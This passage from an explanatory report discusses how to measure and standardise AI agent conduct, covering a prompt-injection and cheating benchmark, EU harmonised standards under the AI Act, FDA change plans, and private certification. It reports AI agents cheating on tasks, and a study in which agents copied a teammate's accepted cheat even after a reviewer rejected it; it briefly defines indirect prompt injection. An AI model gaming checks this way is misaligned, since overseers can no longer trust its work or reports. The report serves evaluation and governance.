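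The tracker meets several conditions for a common benchmark. Gray Swan gives every model the same test, chooses the unit, and publishes its method, the data and a log of changes. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, so a buyer has good reason to treat these two models differently.

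Smaller gaps between scores are weaker evidence of a real difference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its exact rank is uncertain. Models with the same average can also behave very differently. A model that always cheats in five scenarios and never in the other twenty would score 20 per cent, as would one that cheats in a fifth of runs in every scenario. Someone whose work resembles the five scenarios where the first model cheats would much prefer the second. Gray Swan's separate results for each environment help to show such differences.

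The score doesn't predict how often an agent will cheat at work, because the 25 scenarios aren't a random sample of anyone's work. It also doesn't measure how much harm the cheating does. Models that handle one hazard well may handle another badly. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

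Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether each scenario is fair. An independent assessor could inspect the items in confidence, and the company could publish old ones after replacing them.

Even here, the unit of measurement is unclear. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios, but there were only 25 scenarios, so cheating in one would be 4 per cent. The figure makes sense only as a share of runs.

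An agent's score when tested alone may also be a poor predictor of its behaviour in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

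The example organisation could therefore test each of its 500 agents separately and find almost no cheating, then find much more once they started sharing work. The risk should be lower where agents can't see one another's submissions, since cheating spread in the experiments when agents were exposed to it. A standard should require organisations to test agents in the arrangement in which they will work, and to reassess them whenever they are newly connected to each other.

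### How Europe writes its AI standards

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that translates legal requirements into specifications. The European Commission first requests the standard. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, then writes a draft, and national standards bodies invite comments on it during the enquiry stage. A formal vote normally follows. After publication, the Commission checks the text against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

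The citation gives providers that follow the standard a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to any authority that doubts a provider's compliance. A precise standard would make verdicts more consistent, but the presumption would also protect providers that met a vague one. If a standard on human oversight required only a trained person and a stop button, the example organisation could meet it easily, and an authority would have to prove that the organisation's oversight didn't work.

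The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including logging, human oversight and quality management, originally by April 2025. The standards ran late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC, if the enquiry on a draft was positive, the organisations would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

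Several committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note from the international law firm CMS. CEN-CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

Postponing the comments may matter more than skipping the vote. Suppose someone points out during the enquiry that a draft lets companies choose their own unit for counting breaches. If the drafters leave the problem for the next version, companies could enjoy the presumption of conformity under a text with a known flaw, unless the Commission refuses to cite it. But without any standard, each provider interprets the Act for itself, which is worse for comparison. That argument for speed has weakened since lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which had been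 due in August 2026.

EN 18286 on quality management, the first of the standards to win approval, did go through a formal vote. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The other entries below come from the list that Danish Standards published in July:

| Subject | Standard | Latest reported status |
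|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Consultation until 16 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation finished, with a new vote to follow |
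| Bias | prEN 18283 | Sent to the Commission, with consultation expected in September 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Sent to the Commission, with consultation expected in September 2026 |

EN 18286 is a management standard, so following it creates a presumption only about a provider's procedures, not about how often its agents breach a rule. The Commission requested it because ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard, has goals and definitions that don't match the quality management the Act requires. Organisations therefore can't rely on ISO/IEC 42001 certification to show compliance with the Act. The July list doesn't mention human oversight by name, although a draft on another subject may cover it.

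### Approving changes in advance

Agents change faster than committees can revise standards or assessors can repeat full assessments. American regulators have dealt with a similar problem in medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers normally need new permission for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which discourages them from improving the software.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a later change fits the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again.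 Otherwise, the usual rules apply.

For example, a plan might let a company retrain its stroke-detection software on brain scans from new scanners, as long as the software still finds a set share of the strokes in a fixed collection of test images. The plan wouldn't let the company extend the software to detect tumours, because that would be a new use.

The example organisation could have a similar plan for its agents. An assessor might agree in advance that the organisation can move to a newer version of the same model if oversight still stops 87 of 100 fresh planted breaches. Giving the agents access to a payment system would require a new assessment. The plan would avoid repeating the whole assessment after every update, but each change would still have to pass a test.

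Agents are harder to plan for than most medical devices. A stroke detector has one narrow purpose and a fairly clear right answer, whereas a general assistant may take on tasks that nobody listed. A plan that covered "improvements to the agent" would permit almost anything. The FDA can also reject a weak plan and act against a manufacturer that departs from an approved one, while a private assessor may only be able to withdraw a certificate.

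### Revising a standard without losing comparability

A change plan keeps the measure fixed while the system changes. Sometimes the measure has to change too, because someone finds a gap in it or organisations learn to exploit it. Suppose version 3 of the data rule judges each query separately, and version 4 counts a series of small queries as a breach if together they identify a customer. The example organisation's reported breaches might rise from 48 to 60 a day even though its agents behaved exactly as before. Anyone who compared the two years would conclude that the agents had become worse.

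An overlap period solves much of this problem. For three months, the assessor applies both versions to the same conduct and publishes both results. Readers then know that the new definition raises this organisation's figure by 25%, and can roughly adjust earlier figures. Statisticians link old and new price indices in a similar way when they change the goods they track. The adjustment would differ for an organisation whose agents seldom send queries, so each organisation needs its own overlap period. If the full records still exist, it is better to apply the new definition to past years.

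Overlap periods also give organisations time to adapt. When a new European harmonised standard replaces an old one, the Official Journal can set a later date on which the old one stops giving the presumption of conformity. Until then, providers can choose between them, and some will choose the more lenient one. Every verdict should therefore include the version of the standard it was based on.

Version numbers are already common in AI testing. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol come from version 1.1 of its task suite, and Gray Swan's changelog records results under version 2.0 of its prompt injection test. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues records the rule version for individual decisions as a hash of the rules in force.

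Some parts of a standard should be revised more often than others. Schiff recommends "living standards", which their maintainers update as the technology changes, and taskforces that can respond quickly to new problems. That makes sense for test cases, which developers learn to pass, and for lists of known attacks. The unit, the definition of a breach and the error bound should stay the same for several years, because changing them makes new results impossible to compare with old ones. If one of these contains a serious mistake, the maintainers need a way to correct it early, but they should have to publish the reason and measure how the correction affects past results.

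### Who writes the text and who can read it

Standards bodies usually sell their texts, so a customer who reads that a company "conforms to EN 18286" may have to pay to find out what that involves. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified access to the disputed toy safety standards. The ruling helps people who request a text, but it doesn't put every standard online for free.

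Standards bodies say that sales fund their work. Public funding could replace some of that income, and the Commission already gives CEN and CENELEC grants for AI standards. At the very least, the organisation could publish its unit, breach definition and limit beside its verdict, so that customers could understand the result without the full text. Language can also be a barrier. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023, but Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* still presented the German version as news in 2026.

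The experts on the JTC 21 committee decide what counts as a breach, and they join through their national standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC says the committee has the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and civil society groups. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the standards. Schiff is more sceptical, and describes decisions as shifting from legislators to "relatively opaque (and sometimes captured)" technical bodies.

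Being able to join a standards committee does not give everyone the same influence. Drafting takes years of meetings, which a large company can pay an employee to attend. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme, has given more than 900 experts over €7 million for work on information technology standards, but that is roughly €8,000 each, which would not pay for much of anyone's time. Excluding companies would produce worse standards, because they know things about their systems that a committee needs to hear. It would be better for the committee to publish who employs each member, who proposed each important change and how it answered objections.

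On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission for more transparency in how standards organisations develop AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Competing private standards

Private organisations can move faster than official committees. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance. Insurance gives the company a reason to measure accurately, because an insurer that certifies unsafe agents may have to pay for the damage. But an insurer mainly needs to predict claims, and customers don't file claims for leaks they never discover.

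Joshi and colleagues cite the standard's control B006, which is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". The standard deliberately leaves open how software should do this. Organisations can then choose methods that suit their systems, but a common benchmark still needs a way to measure the result. Taken literally, "prevent" means that no unauthorised action ever occurs, and no sample can prove that. If auditors decide for themselves how many unauthorised actions are acceptable, two systems with the same certificate could have very different breach rates.

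When official bodies avoid a subject, they leave room for private standards. In April 2026, US banking regulators excluded agentic AI from their new guidance on managing model risk but reminded banks that they were still responsible for it. Each bank therefore has to choose or invent its own measure.

Schiff analysed more than 500 AI standards and found that their overlapping demands confuse organisations and encourage superficial compliance. When several standards measure the same conduct differently, an organisation can pick whichever makes it look best. A large number of standards can still work together. Schiff cites research that identified over 250 technical standards in a single laptop, and laptops work because most of those standards govern different parts.

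Competition between standards can still be useful while nobody knows which test works best. To keep the results comparable, regulators or large customers could require every certificate to include the same few figures, such as the number of outgoing actions, the number of breaches found, the number of actions checked and the share of planted breaches stopped. AIUC-1 and its rivals could then compete on their methods for testing and improving agents, and customers could compare agents using the same figures.
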